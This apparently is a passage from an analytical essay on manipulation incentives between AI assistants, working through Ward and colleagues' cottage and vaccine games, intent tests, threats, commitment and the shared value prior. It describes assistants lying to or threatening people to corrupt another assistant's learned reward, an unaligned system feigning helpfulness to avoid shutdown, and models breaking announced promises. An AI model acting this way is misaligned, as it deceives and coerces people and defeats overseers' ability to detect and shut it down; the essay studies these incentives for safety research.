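If Tom's request never reaches his assistant, the assistant relies on his earlier holidays and books the lake. The message fools Tom as before, and he says the same thing, but Marta's assistant gains nothing.

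The incentive also disappears if Tom's assistant can learn θ_T and the relevant facts another way. Suppose it has learned from years of holidays that he loves to swim, and has confirmed on the lake's website that swimming is allowed. His request then gives it no new information about which cottage would suit him, and an assistant that maximises his reward books the lake cottage.

The assistant doesn't need to be certain for this to work. Suppose its other evidence puts the odds at 9 to 1 that Tom would be happier by the lake, and it thinks he is 20 times as likely to ask for the hills if he would be happier there than if he would be happier by the lake. After he asks for the hills, the odds are 9 to 20, or a 31% chance that the lake is better, so it books the hills. If the odds had started at 99 to 1, they would now be 99 to 20, or an 83% chance, and it would still book the lake. The same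 lie gains the manipulator 8 in the first case and 0 in the second. But an assistant this confident would also overrule Tom if he had honestly gone off swimming, which is a serious drawback of this protection.

When Tom makes the booking himself, Marta's assistant again gains 8, but the path is now D(A_M) ⇢ D(H_T) → R_M, which doesn't include Tom's assistant. This is ordinary deception aimed at what a person does. People deceived each other this way long before machines could learn, and no improvement in how Tom's assistant learns would protect him from it. Both paths may exist at once if Tom sometimes books for himself and sometimes leaves it to his assistant, which would give a manipulator two reasons to send the same message.

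### A changed mind and a changed estimate

Marta's assistant could also get the same 8 points by using the photographs that make Tom lose interest in swimming. Tom's assistant would then be right to book the hills. Ward's diagram omits this case because it has no arrow from D(A_M) to θ_T.

If Tom's assistant has an independent source of information about his preferences, there is nothing to gain from sending it a false message, because the source still shows that he prefers the lake. The source doesn't protect Tom against the photographs, because after he sees them, any accurate source would show that he now prefers the hills.

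Real cases are often harder to classify. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that analyses of this kind assume a clean boundary between a person's beliefs and preferences, which may not exist. If Tom hears every day for a year that lakes are dirty, it may be impossible to tell whether he now has a false belief about lakes or really dislikes them.

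Changing the learned reward is also only a way to change behaviour. Ward and colleagues explained in their 2022 paper that agents may want to influence each other's policies, which depend on reward functions, which in reward learning depend on what people do. Marta's assistant benefits from a wrong estimate in another assistant's memory only if that estimate changes a booking. If it could book the lake first, it would have no need to lie. Securing the learning process therefore closes one route to influencing the other assistant's behaviour, but a manipulator may look for another.

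Still, changing what the assistant learns has an advantage over the other routes. The assistant can keep acting on what it has learned, so one message could affect every holiday it books for Tom until something corrects the estimate.

### The 2022 definition

By 2022 Ward and colleagues had redefined a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target player's action in a way that lowers the target's utility, meaning its expected reward. They called an incentive to influence the target in a way that raises its utility a cooperation incentive.

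"Influence incentive" is a technical term here, and it depends on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give the formal version. At an equilibrium π, player i has an incentive to influence a variable V if there is some policy π′_i, not a best response to what the others are doing, such that

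V(π) ≠ V(π′_i, π′_−i)

for every set of policies π′_−i with which the others could best respond to π′_i. Put less formally, if the player had done something worse for itself, V would have turned out differently however well the others adjusted.

The example is a game between an AI system and a person who can shut it down. The system is equally likely to be aligned with the person (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), and only the system observes V. It can help people (D_S = 1) or not (D_S = −1), and the person can leave it running (D_T = 1) or shut it down (D_T = −1). The system's reward is V·D_S + 10·D_T, and the person's is V·D_T.

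An unaligned system loses 2 by helping, because V·D_S falls from 1 to −1, but gains 20 if that keeps it running, because 10·D_T rises from −10 to 10. So in one equilibrium, the system always helps and the person never shuts it down. If the system instead helped only when aligned, the person's best response would be to shut it down whenever it didn't help, which would happen half the time. The person's decision would differ, so the system has an influence incentive over that decision.

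By the same numbers, this is manipulation under the 2022 definition. When the system always helps, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is aligned, and the person's expected reward is 0. If the system had revealed its type, the person would have shut down exactly the unaligned systems and had an expected reward of 1. Always helping raises the system's expected reward from 1 to 10.

The new definition differs from the one in the 2021 talk in three ways. It compares actual policies, whereas the 2021 definition required only that paths exist. It includes side effects, because the variable need not be useful to the agent that influences it. It also requires the target to end up worse off, whereas in 2021 the manipulator only had to be able to affect the target's reward, in either direction.

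To see what the last change does, suppose algae really have closed the lake, Tom hasn't heard, and Marta only wants the view. Her assistant tells Tom the truth. He asks for the hills, his assistant books them, and Marta gets the lake. Every arrow is the same as in the original story, so this is a manipulation incentive by the 2021 conditions. But if a lakeside week without swimming is worth 1 to Tom and a week in the hills is worth 3, he has gained 2, so the 2022 definition counts what Marta's assistant did as cooperation, which is plainly the better answer.

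The definition is less convincing elsewhere. It has no condition about truth, so an accurate remark about the hills that leads Tom to a choice he regrets would count as manipulation if his regret was foreseeable. One commenter on the online summary argued that the definition is far too broad, since every action lowers somebody's expected utility given enough knowledge of the future. After a reply, the commenter conceded that this argument fails when an agent talks to one person and only that person's utility matters, but maintained that almost all communication with groups would still count. That seems right, because if Marta's assistant posts a true notice that the lake is open, people who already knew will face more competition for the cottage. The objection matters little for the one-to-one case that Ward was studying.

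The reliance on equilibrium also makes it harder for lies to fit the definition. In a Nash equilibrium, Tom's policy is a best response to that of Marta's assistant. If the assistant always says that the lake is closed, his best response is to ignore it, and the lie achieves nothing. The original story therefore needs an explanation of why Tom believes the message. He might be unable to tell who sent it, and most such messages might come from people with no stake in the matter. Believing them would then be his best policy overall, and the lie would work. Threats fit the definition more easily, because giving in to a credible threat can be sensible. The 2022 paper's example, a game about vaccines, uses a threat.

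*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) later made such games easier to examine by combining Koller and Milch's diagrams with a full theory of cause and effect. With this framework, a researcher can change one part of a game, such as the link between Tom and his assistant, and ask what would be true in every equilibrium once all the players had adapted.

### Did the agent mean to do it?

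The 2022 definition includes side effects, so it can't distinguish an agent that meant to change what another assistant learned from one that did so by accident. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for whether an agent intended an outcome of its action. The agent intended it if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been certain to bring about the outcome.

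In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but he didn't intend that, because he would have lit it even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Suppose Tom's assistant would have concluded that he preferred the hills whatever Marta's assistant did. Silence would then have served Marta just as well as the lie, so her assistant intended the change in the learned reward. It also intended Tom's request and the booking, because an agent that intends a goal also intends the steps needed to reach it. For example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

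In a contrasting case, Marta has already had her holiday at the lake, won't be going back, and wants a refund. Her assistant posts an exaggerated complaint about the water. Tom reads it and asks his assistant for a holiday in the hills, and his assistant learns the wrong thing about him. Marta's assistant would have posted the complaint to get the refund even if Tom's had been certain to make that mistake anyway, so the change in the learned reward was a side effect. This is still manipulation under the 2022 definition, because Tom lost out and her assistant's best policy caused his loss, but not under the 2021 conditions, because no path leads from Tom's booking to Marta's reward.

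Tom misses his swim in both cases, but they need different remedies. A developer could prevent the deliberate lie by removing what Marta's assistant stands to gain from Tom's booking, but that wouldn't prevent the complaint, because it never depended on Tom.

What an agent intends also depends on what it believes. If Marta's assistant thinks that Tom books his own holidays, it intends to change his booking and can't intend to change what his assistant learns. Ward and colleagues proved that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, the same condition as for a control incentive. On this point, their 2024 work is closer to the talk than to the 2022 definition. The proof covers a single decision, so applying it to Marta and Tom requires treating everyone except the manipulator as a fixed part of its surroundings.

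They also propose a version that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs. If the agent acts differently once an outcome is guaranteed, it had intended to bring that outcome about. They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4, with a user who feared they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

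The method can point to the wrong intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It is much more likely that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, as the method would imply. Anyone testing a real manipulator this way would have to hold fixed what the other assistant learns without giving the manipulator anything else to react to.

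### Covertness, and four ways to sort the cases

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier accounts of manipulation and found that they vary along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are mainly concerned with systems that manipulate people even though no designer intended it. This fits Marta's position, since she may not know what her assistant told Tom.

In these terms, Ward's talk is about incentives, and the 2022 definition adds harm. Carroll and colleagues think an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system that acts at random could manipulate somebody by chance, and a system may fail to exploit an incentive because it had too little training or ability. They also doubt that harm is essential. Making organ donation the default works partly because people don't bother to change it. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, while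 others would say bypassing people's judgment is a harm in itself.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It is one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, but neither of Ward's definitions includes it. The table applies the criteria to four cases from Marta and Tom's story.

| What Marta's assistant does | Manipulation incentive in 2021? | Manipulation incentive in 2022? | Intends to change what Tom's assistant learns? | Covert? |
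|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about the lake | Yes | Yes, if Tom has reason to believe such messages | Yes | Yes |
| Truthfully warns of algae | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Openly threatens to get Tom's holiday cancelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Posts a complaint to get a refund | No | Yes | No | No |

If manipulation had to be covert, the threat would count as coercion instead, because Tom knows exactly what is happening to him. Yet his assistant may see only a request for the hills and learn the same false lesson as it would from the lie. Either Tom or his assistant might be unaware of the interference, but what the assistant learns depends on its own ignorance, not Tom's. Ward's choice to leave covertness out therefore makes sense for this problem, even if it stretches the ordinary meaning of "manipulation".

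Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A person's starting point is a poor baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better. The 2022 definition also requires such a comparison, which is easy to make in a game with known rewards. Outside such a game, someone has to estimate what Tom would have asked for without the message.

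### Was the problem neglected?

In 2022, Ward and colleagues described the problem as neglected. A commenter on the online summary praised it but pointed to "my 2018 paper", on failures involving several agents. The description fits Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the 2022 paper does not cite.

Two of the five types of failure that Manheim had already described are similar to manipulating a person's feedback to change what their assistant learns. In "input spoofing and filtering", an opposing agent feeds false evidence to a system that learns, or hides true evidence from it, as when somebody floods a rating site with fake reviews. In "goal co-option", an opposing agent controls the computer that the victim runs on, or something else the victim relies on, and may change the victim's reward function directly.

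However, his models have only an opponent and a victim, with no person in between from whose sincere feedback the victim learns its goals. Manheim wrote that the examples mostly concern two parties, and that this would leave out strategies in which agents manipulate others indirectly. Marta's assistant uses such a strategy. It never lies to Tom's assistant or touches its code, and the misleading evidence comes from Tom, the person his assistant has most reason to trust. The commenter also acknowledged that the 2022 work dealt better with these particular cases. It is therefore fair to call manipulation through another person's feedback "neglected", but the word is too strong for the general idea that one agent might gain by corrupting what another learns.

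## 2022: the vaccine game worked through with numbers

The main example in the 2022 paper is a game about vaccines. During a pandemic, two people each use an AI assistant to make two types of vaccine, which they value differently. One assistant can gain by stopping the other person from saying which type they prefer. Ward and colleagues published the game only in outline, without most of the numbers needed to check this claim. With plausible numbers filled in, the claim holds, but the gain is small and depends on several assumptions.

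### The published outline

Let the two people be Marta and Tom again. Each team's reward function is

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of doses of each type, and θ is θ_M for Marta and θ_T for Tom. The people say which type they prefer, and then the assistants make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. Apart from the second team, this is the office-supplies game, with doses of type 1 and type 2 in place of paperclips and staples.

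In the paper, Marta's assistant can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines, which Tom's assistant cannot do. Ward and colleagues conclude that Tom's best policy is to give in and provide "no veridical [truthful] feedback". In the online summary, Marta's assistant instead poisons Tom, so he gives no feedback at all. In both versions, Tom's assistant learns nothing useful from him about θ_T.

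Unlike poison, a threat works only if Tom believes it, but if it succeeds, nobody has to destroy anything.

### Filling in the payoffs

The published text doesn't give anyone's payoff, or how likely each value of θ is. It also leaves open whether the assistants make one batch between them or one each. The following reconstruction, which is not Ward and colleagues' own, assumes that:

- each assistant makes one batch
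- Marta and Tom both benefit from every dose, whichever assistant made it
- θ_M and θ_T are independent, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely
- people name the type they really prefer unless somebody interferes.

The second assumption fits the published formula, which counts all existing vaccines regardless of who made them. The example also needs this assumption, because if Marta benefited only from her own assistant's doses, she would have no reason to care what Tom's assistant made.

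Suppose Tom says he prefers type 1. His assistant infers that θ_T is between 1/2 and 1, with an average of 3/4, so 90 doses of type 1 are worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 to him on average. A batch with 50 of each type is worth 50 to anybody, because 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50. The assistant therefore makes 90 doses of type 1. Likewise, if Tom says he prefers type 2, it makes 90 doses of that type. If he says nothing, it makes 50 of each, since 90 of either type would be worth only 45 to him on average, as in the office-supplies game.

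Tom's preference is unrelated to Marta's, so if he speaks, his assistant is equally likely to make either type. The batch is worth 90θ_M to Marta in one case and 90(1 − θ_M) in the other, which averages 45. If Tom is silent, the batch is worth 50 to her. On average, then, Marta gains 5 from his silence and Tom loses 17.5. Her average gain is the same for every value of θ_M, so her assistant has a reason to silence Tom before it has learned anything about what she wants.

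Marta gains from Tom's silence because a mixed batch contains 100 doses instead of 90, and each of the ten extra doses is worth 1/2 to her on average. If a mixed batch had only 40 doses of each type, Tom's assistant would make 90 doses of one type even if he said nothing, and Marta would gain nothing from his silence.

Silencing Tom benefits Marta on average, but it can backfire. If he would have named the type she likes less, his assistant's batch would have been worth 22.5 to her on average, so his silence leaves her 27.5 better off. If he would have named her favourite, the batch would have been worth 67.5 on average, so his silence leaves her 17.5 worse off. A manipulator that knew in advance what Tom would say would silence him only when he disagreed with Marta, which would raise its average gain from 5 to 13.75.

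Suppose θ_M = 0.8 and θ_T = 0.3, so Marta prefers type 1 and Tom prefers type 2. If Tom says he prefers type 2, his assistant makes 90 doses of it, worth 90 × 0.2 = 18 to Marta and 90 × 0.7 = 63 to him. If he is silent, the batch is worth 50 to each of them, which is 32 more for Marta and 13 less for Tom.

The few targets with θ_T between 4/9 and 5/9 would be better off silent. For example, someone with θ_T = 0.52 gets 46.8 from 90 doses of their favourite type but 50 from the mixed batch. If these people could choose to say nothing without any threat, the manipulator's average gain would be 4.4 instead of 5, and the target's average loss would be 17.8 instead of 17.5, so the assumption that everybody names a type makes little difference.

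### Forcing Tom to name Marta's favourite

A person can also give false feedback. Suppose Marta's assistant demands that Tom name whichever type Marta prefers. Half the time that is also Tom's favourite, and the rest of the time he has to lie.

If Tom's assistant doesn't know about the threat, it believes him and makes 90 doses of Marta's favourite. If it does know, it can tell that his words depend on θ_M and carry no information about θ_T, so it acts as if he had said nothing. Economists have long studied a similar situation called cheap talk, in which a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) explain in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that every standard game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Tom's situation differs from cheap talk because the wrong words would get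 the vaccines destroyed, but his assistant has just as much reason to ignore what he says.

The table gives the average value of the batch that Tom's assistant makes.

| What Tom does | What his assistant makes | Value to Marta | Value to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names his own favourite | 90 of his favourite | 45 | 67.5 |
| Says nothing | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| Names Marta's favourite, and his assistant believes him | 90 of her favourite | 67.5 | 45 |
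| Names Marta's favourite, and his assistant knows about the threat | 50 of each | 50 | 50 |

Tom would not be protected if his assistant merely suspected that somebody had forced him to say what he said. Let p be the probability the assistant assigns to this. The 90 doses are then worth 67.5 − 22.5p to Tom on average, which is more than the 50 he is sure to get from a mixed batch as long as p is below 7/9. Below that threshold, the assistant would do best to act on his statement even if it thought the statement was probably forced.

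Silence gains the manipulator less, but it works even when Tom's assistant knows exactly what has happened, because the assistant has no way to get the missing information. A forced statement gains more only while the assistant is unaware of the threat. In a Nash equilibrium, Tom's assistant would not keep believing him if Marta's assistant threatened him every time.

### Why Tom gives in

Marta's assistant also makes a batch, which in the concrete case is 90 doses of type 1, worth 72 to Marta and 27 to Tom. The next table adds these values to those of the other batch.

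| | Total for Marta | Total for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 90 | 90 |
| Tom gives in and says nothing | 122 | 77 |
| Tom names type 1, and his assistant believes him | 144 | 54 |
| Tom names type 2, and Marta's assistant destroys everything | 0 | 0 |

If Tom is sure that Marta's assistant will carry out the threat, he has to choose between 77 and 0, so he gives in. Every other target would do the same, because a mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ_T is. Since everyone gives in, a target's response in this version reveals nothing about their preferences, although Ward and colleagues point out that a person's response to a threat can do so.

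The threat can work even if Tom isn't certain it is real. If he thinks it is real with probability q, speaking honestly is worth 90(1 − q) to him, so he does better to say nothing once q is above about 14%. Naming type 1 is a bigger demand and needs a more convincing threat. If he expects his assistant to believe him, he should comply only if q is above 40%. A person who cared only about type 2 would get nothing by naming type 1, so they would have no reason to obey even a threat certain to be real.

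### Why the threat needs commitment

Suppose Tom ignores the threat and names type 2. The vaccines are worth 90 to Marta, and if her assistant destroys them she gets nothing. An assistant that did the best thing for her at that point would leave them alone. If Tom knows this, he can safely say what he wants.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) says the defining feature of a threat is that a person says they will do something they would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the time came. His example is someone who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes a window. The companion knows he won't do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

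Commitment solves this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or brings a large loss. In Schelling's analysis, the penalty for backing out has to be greater than the loss from carrying out the threat. Marta's assistant would therefore have to face a penalty of more than 90 for sparing the vaccines, or be unable to spare them.

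Without commitment, the game still has a Nash equilibrium in which Tom gives in. Marta's assistant plans to destroy the vaccines if he speaks, and he stays silent because of that plan. The assistant loses nothing by planning this because it never has to follow through. A stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules this out by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The 2022 definition of a manipulation incentive requires only a Nash equilibrium, so an empty threat would satisfy it. By assuming commitment, Ward and colleagues made their example convincing under the stricter concept too.

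The threat also has to reach Tom before he speaks. Schelling describes a threat as a commitment to respond in a certain way to the other player's move, so it is useless if the other player has already moved or never hears it. Carrying out the threat does not have to hurt the target more than the person making it. Schelling's example is a man who threatens to blow his brains out onto someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If he has arranged things so that he must do it, the threat works as well as one to throw his scrambled eggs.

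Committing to a threat is risky, however, if the target might not respond as expected. Across all possible preferences, Marta's average total is 112.5 without a threat and 117.5 with a successful one. If Tom speaks anyway with probability r, perhaps because he misunderstands the message, the average with a threat falls to 117.5(1 − r), which is less than 112.5 once r is above about 4%. Because the threat risks the entire stock of vaccine for an average gain of only 5, a sensible manipulator would need to be very confident that Tom would stay silent, or know that he and Marta disagreed. In the concrete case, where they do disagree, the threat is worthwhile as long as r is below about 26%.

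### Whether assistants can commit

An AI assistant might be able to make more credible commitments than its user. Marta would presumably hesitate to destroy vaccines in a pandemic, and Tom could count on that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AI agents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly predicts that assistants that can commit credibly will get better results for their users, possibly at other people's expense. Its example is a driver heading towards another car who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

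According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents with such powers were not yet widespread in early 2025. An announcement by a language model is not enough. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round, the models planned privately, announced an action and then acted. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so a threat that one model took seriously might mean little to another.

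*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. The researchers assigned the promises, and the models faced no penalty for breaking them. A manipulator in the vaccine game would need something stronger than a promise, such as a program that destroys the vaccines automatically and can't be switched off by anyone.

Tom could make his own commitment to speak whatever happened. If Marta's assistant knew about it, it would gain nothing by threatening him. But if each side committed before learning of the other's commitment, the vaccines would be lost.

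In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested a defence that avoids such a standoff. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the threat fails, Bob is unharmed.

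Across 101 scenarios, extra training worked much better than simple instructions at making models treat both threats alike. So did having a model translate the threat to burn money into the original kind before responding. This defence would not help Tom much, because it limits the harm from threats that somebody carries out, whereas he loses by giving in. It also depends on changing what an AI agent cares about, and the threat in the vaccine game is aimed at a person.

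### What one example can prove

One example is enough to prove that an incentive to manipulate can exist. In the reconstruction, an assistant that only serves its user can gain by preventing another person's assistant from learning what that person wants. That person is worse off on average, so this is manipulation under the 2022 definition.

Ward and colleagues chose the batch sizes and gave one assistant an extraordinary power, so the example doesn't show how common such incentives are. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system's incentives to manipulate people depend on how much power it has to influence them. In this example, they also depend on how much people disagree. With the other averages unchanged, Marta would lose by silencing Tom if they preferred the same type more than about 61% of the time. The remedy Ward and colleagues propose also relies on agreement, since it has assistants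 assume that θ_M and θ_T differ by less than 1/18.

In this example, Marta's assistant may not need to influence Tom's feedback at all. If it can destroy all the vaccines, it could threaten Tom's assistant directly and demand 90 doses of Marta's favourite. Tom's assistant would comply, because even the wrong vaccine is better for Tom than none. Marta would get an average of 67.5 from that batch, however much Tom's assistant knew, compared with 50 if Tom were silent. Threatening Tom makes sense only if his assistant is harder to pressure than he is, for example because its developer trained it never to give in to threats.

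## 2022: assuming that people want similar things

The remedy that Ward and colleagues propose is to change what assistants believe about people in general. A prior is what an agent believes before it sees any evidence, and their shared value prior is a built-in assumption that different people's preferences are close to one another. They write it as

‖θ_M − θ_T‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two people's preferences and ε (epsilon) is a small number. In the vaccine game, each person's preference is a single number, so the distance is simply the difference between the two.

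An assistant with a prior that people want similar things can learn about its own user by watching someone else. If Tom asks for type 1, he probably values it, so Marta probably does too, and her assistant has learned something about θ_M. This works only if Tom speaks freely, because if the assistant silences him or tells him what to say, it can't learn what he values from his request. Ward and colleagues argue that an agent will manipulate someone's action if doing so is worth more to the agent than observing what the action would have been. The prior makes observing more valuable, which reduces the incentive to manipulate.

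They claim that manipulation no longer benefits the manipulator in the vaccine game if Marta's assistant uses the prior with an ε of 1/18 or less. They don't derive this number, but it follows from the batch sizes.

### Where 1/18 comes from

A mixed batch, worth 50 to anybody, is best when 90 doses of either single type would be worth no more than that:

90θ ≤ 50 and 90(1 − θ) ≤ 50,

which means that θ is between 4/9 and 5/9. This band extends 1/18 on either side of 1/2.

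Suppose Marta names type 1 and Tom names type 2. Then θ_M is at least 1/2 and θ_T is at most 1/2. If θ_M and θ_T differ by less than 1/18, both are within 1/18 of 1/2, so both are in the band. For example, if θ_M = 0.52 and θ_T = 0.49, each person would be better off with a mixed batch than with 90 doses of the type they named.

Marta's assistant could not have learned this from her alone. When she names type 1, the assistant estimates θ_M at 3/4 and plans to make 90 doses. Tom's disagreement shows that her preference is only slight, so the assistant switches to the mixed batch.

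### What it costs to silence Tom

The following calculation of that information's value is not Ward and colleagues' own. It uses the payoffs from the reconstructed vaccine game. Every value of θ_M from 0 to 1 is still equally likely, but θ_T is now equally likely to be anywhere within 1/18 of θ_M. Only Marta's assistant has the prior. Tom's assistant relies on what Tom tells it, and makes a mixed batch if he says nothing.

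Marta and Tom then name different types only one time in 36. The table gives the average value of each batch to Marta.

| | Tom speaks | Tom is silent | Cost of silencing him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch from Tom's assistant | 67.41 | 50 | 17.41 |
| Batch from Marta's assistant | 67.59 | 67.5 | 0.09 |
| Total | 135 | 117.5 | 17.5 |

Without the prior, Marta's assistant expects to gain 5 by silencing Tom. With the prior, it expects to lose 17.5, so Ward and colleagues are right that the incentive disappears. But the lost information accounts for only 0.09 of that loss. The other 17.41 is because Tom almost always wants what Marta wants, so his assistant would make what she wants anyway.

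A looser prior separates the two effects completely. Suppose Marta's assistant assumes only that the two people differ by less than 1/4. If Marta names type 1 and Tom names type 2, its average estimate of θ_M falls from 3/4 to 7/12. This is still above 5/9, so it makes 90 doses of type 1 whatever Tom says. Observing Tom therefore has no value, but silencing him would still result in a loss of 15.6. In this game, the prior deters manipulation mainly by lowering the value of influencing Tom. Ward and colleagues emphasise that the prior raises the value of observing him, but it does little of that here.

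The proportions depend on how much Marta has told her assistant. If she had said nothing, her assistant would have to rely on Tom's answer, which would be worth 17.4 to its own batch. Information would then account for half the loss from silencing him.

They also depend on the kind of manipulation. Suppose Marta's assistant makes Tom name her favourite type and his assistant believes him. This improves the batch from Tom's assistant by 0.09 on average, but Marta's assistant loses 0.09 because it no longer learns when Tom disagrees. The gain and the loss cancel at ε = 1/18, and for any smaller ε the loss exceeds the gain. Here the published explanation is correct, although very little is at stake.

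A more serious limitation is that everyone in the vaccine game benefits from every dose. In the cottage story, similar tastes cause the conflict. If Marta's assistant assumes that Tom likes what she likes, it will expect him to want the lake cottage too, and its lie still gains her 8. To outweigh that gain, whatever it might learn about her by listening to him would have to be worth more than 8. The prior helps when the same outcome can satisfy people who agree, but it can make matters worse when they compete for something only one of them can have.

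### The drawbacks, and Shah's objection

Ward and colleagues list five drawbacks themselves:

- as the manipulator becomes certain of its reward, it has less to gain from observing the target
- some manipulation is informative too, since a target's response to a threat can reveal their preferences
- influencing the target may be worth more than observing them even with the prior
- the prior may be false, and assistants that misread people may fail to cooperate
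- the manipulator may use the target as an "information pump", interrogating them to extract as much as it can.

The prior gives an assistant a reason to want Tom's honest answer, but no reason to let anyone else hear it. Suppose Marta's assistant could question Tom privately before he spoke to his own. It could then silence him only when he disagreed with her, gaining an average of 6.7 each time it did so. This is harmless if the prior is true, because if Tom disagrees, he is in the band and would also prefer the mixed batch, but he may lose a lot if the prior is false.

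Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment on Ward's online summary of the paper whether the prior was "a temporary solution at best". He argued that an assistant eventually learns as much as it can about its reward and then starts manipulating the target. He was already wary of assumptions that might be false, and thought them particularly bad if their benefits were only temporary.

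Ward replied that he had raised both problems himself. He called the first "updated deference". An AI that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. He suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance by assuming that people are unsure of their own preferences or that their preferences change over time. Ward wrote "I'm not sure I endorse the SVP" (the shared value prior), but he thought it was the right type of solution because it was an assumption about the training environment that might encourage cooperation. He had found it hard to think of anything more robust.

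Shah's objection is correct about the value of observing. Suppose Marta's assistant already knows that θ_M is 0.8. It then can't learn anything more about her by listening to Tom. But if it still believes that θ_T is within 1/18 of 0.8, it expects him to ask for type 1. His assistant's batch would then be worth 72 to Marta, and silencing him would reduce that to 50. Averaged over every θ_M, the loss from silencing him falls only from 17.5 to 17.4. An assistant that knew θ_M exactly would have reason to silence Tom only when θ_M was in the band, which happens one time in nine, and on average Tom would also gain from being silenced in those cases.

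So the deterrent can still work after the manipulator is no longer uncertain about its own user, provided that the two people really want similar things. If they don't, an assistant will discover this as it learns more. An assistant that learned that θ_M was 0.8 and θ_T was 0.3 would have to give up the prior, and silencing Tom would again gain Marta 32. A designer could prevent this by making the prior impossible to revise, but the assistant would then keep misreading one person or both.

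Ward's suggestions for prolonging uncertainty have their own drawbacks. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps a person who doesn't know their own reward function but learns about it from the results of their choices. The robot sees the person's choices but not the rewards. An assistant would take longer to understand such a person, but the person would keep learning, so this mostly delays Shah's problem. The assistant would also learn less from the person's early choices.

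Allowing for changing preferences can give a system a reason to influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, so converting him scores −100, but once he is converted, each further dose of conspiracy content scores 100. A system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him if it has more than two steps. One that always uses his initial preferences won't, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. An assistant that expected Marta's preferences to change might therefore still have reason to learn from Tom's answers, but it would also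 have a reason to influence what Marta wants.

### When the prior is false

Ward and colleagues call the prior realistic in "open-ended and general domains" and cite three works in support, but none of them shows that people's preferences are close. One is Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*, a psychology book subtitled *Why Good People Are Divided by Politics and Religion*. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel looks for fair principles that people could endorse "despite widespread variation in people's moral beliefs". The third, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), tests whether language models can predict widespread moral judgments. As *DailyDilemmas* (2024) points out, that test concentrated on clear-cut scenarios with widely accepted standards, so it was bound to find agreement. Even people who agree on moral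 questions, such as whether stealing is wrong, can have different preferences about other things, such as which vaccine they want.

The next table gives the average total value of both batches in the reconstructed game when θ_M and θ_T are in fact unrelated and Tom's assistant relies only on Tom.

| Marta's assistant | Total for Marta | Total for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Has no prior and does not interfere | 112.5 | 112.5 |
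| Has no prior and silences Tom | 117.5 | 95 |
| Holds the false prior | 103.75 | 126.25 |

The false prior still protects Tom, because believing it is enough to deter Marta's assistant, but it leaves Marta worse off. When Tom disagrees with her, which is half the time, her assistant wrongly concludes that she has no strong preference. If θ_M is 0.8, it makes a mixed batch worth 50 to her when it could have made one worth 72, even though she told it which type she wanted. Tom benefits from this mistake, and he and Marta together do slightly better than if her assistant had done as she asked. That is a reasonable result for society, but it might well lead Marta to look for another assistant.

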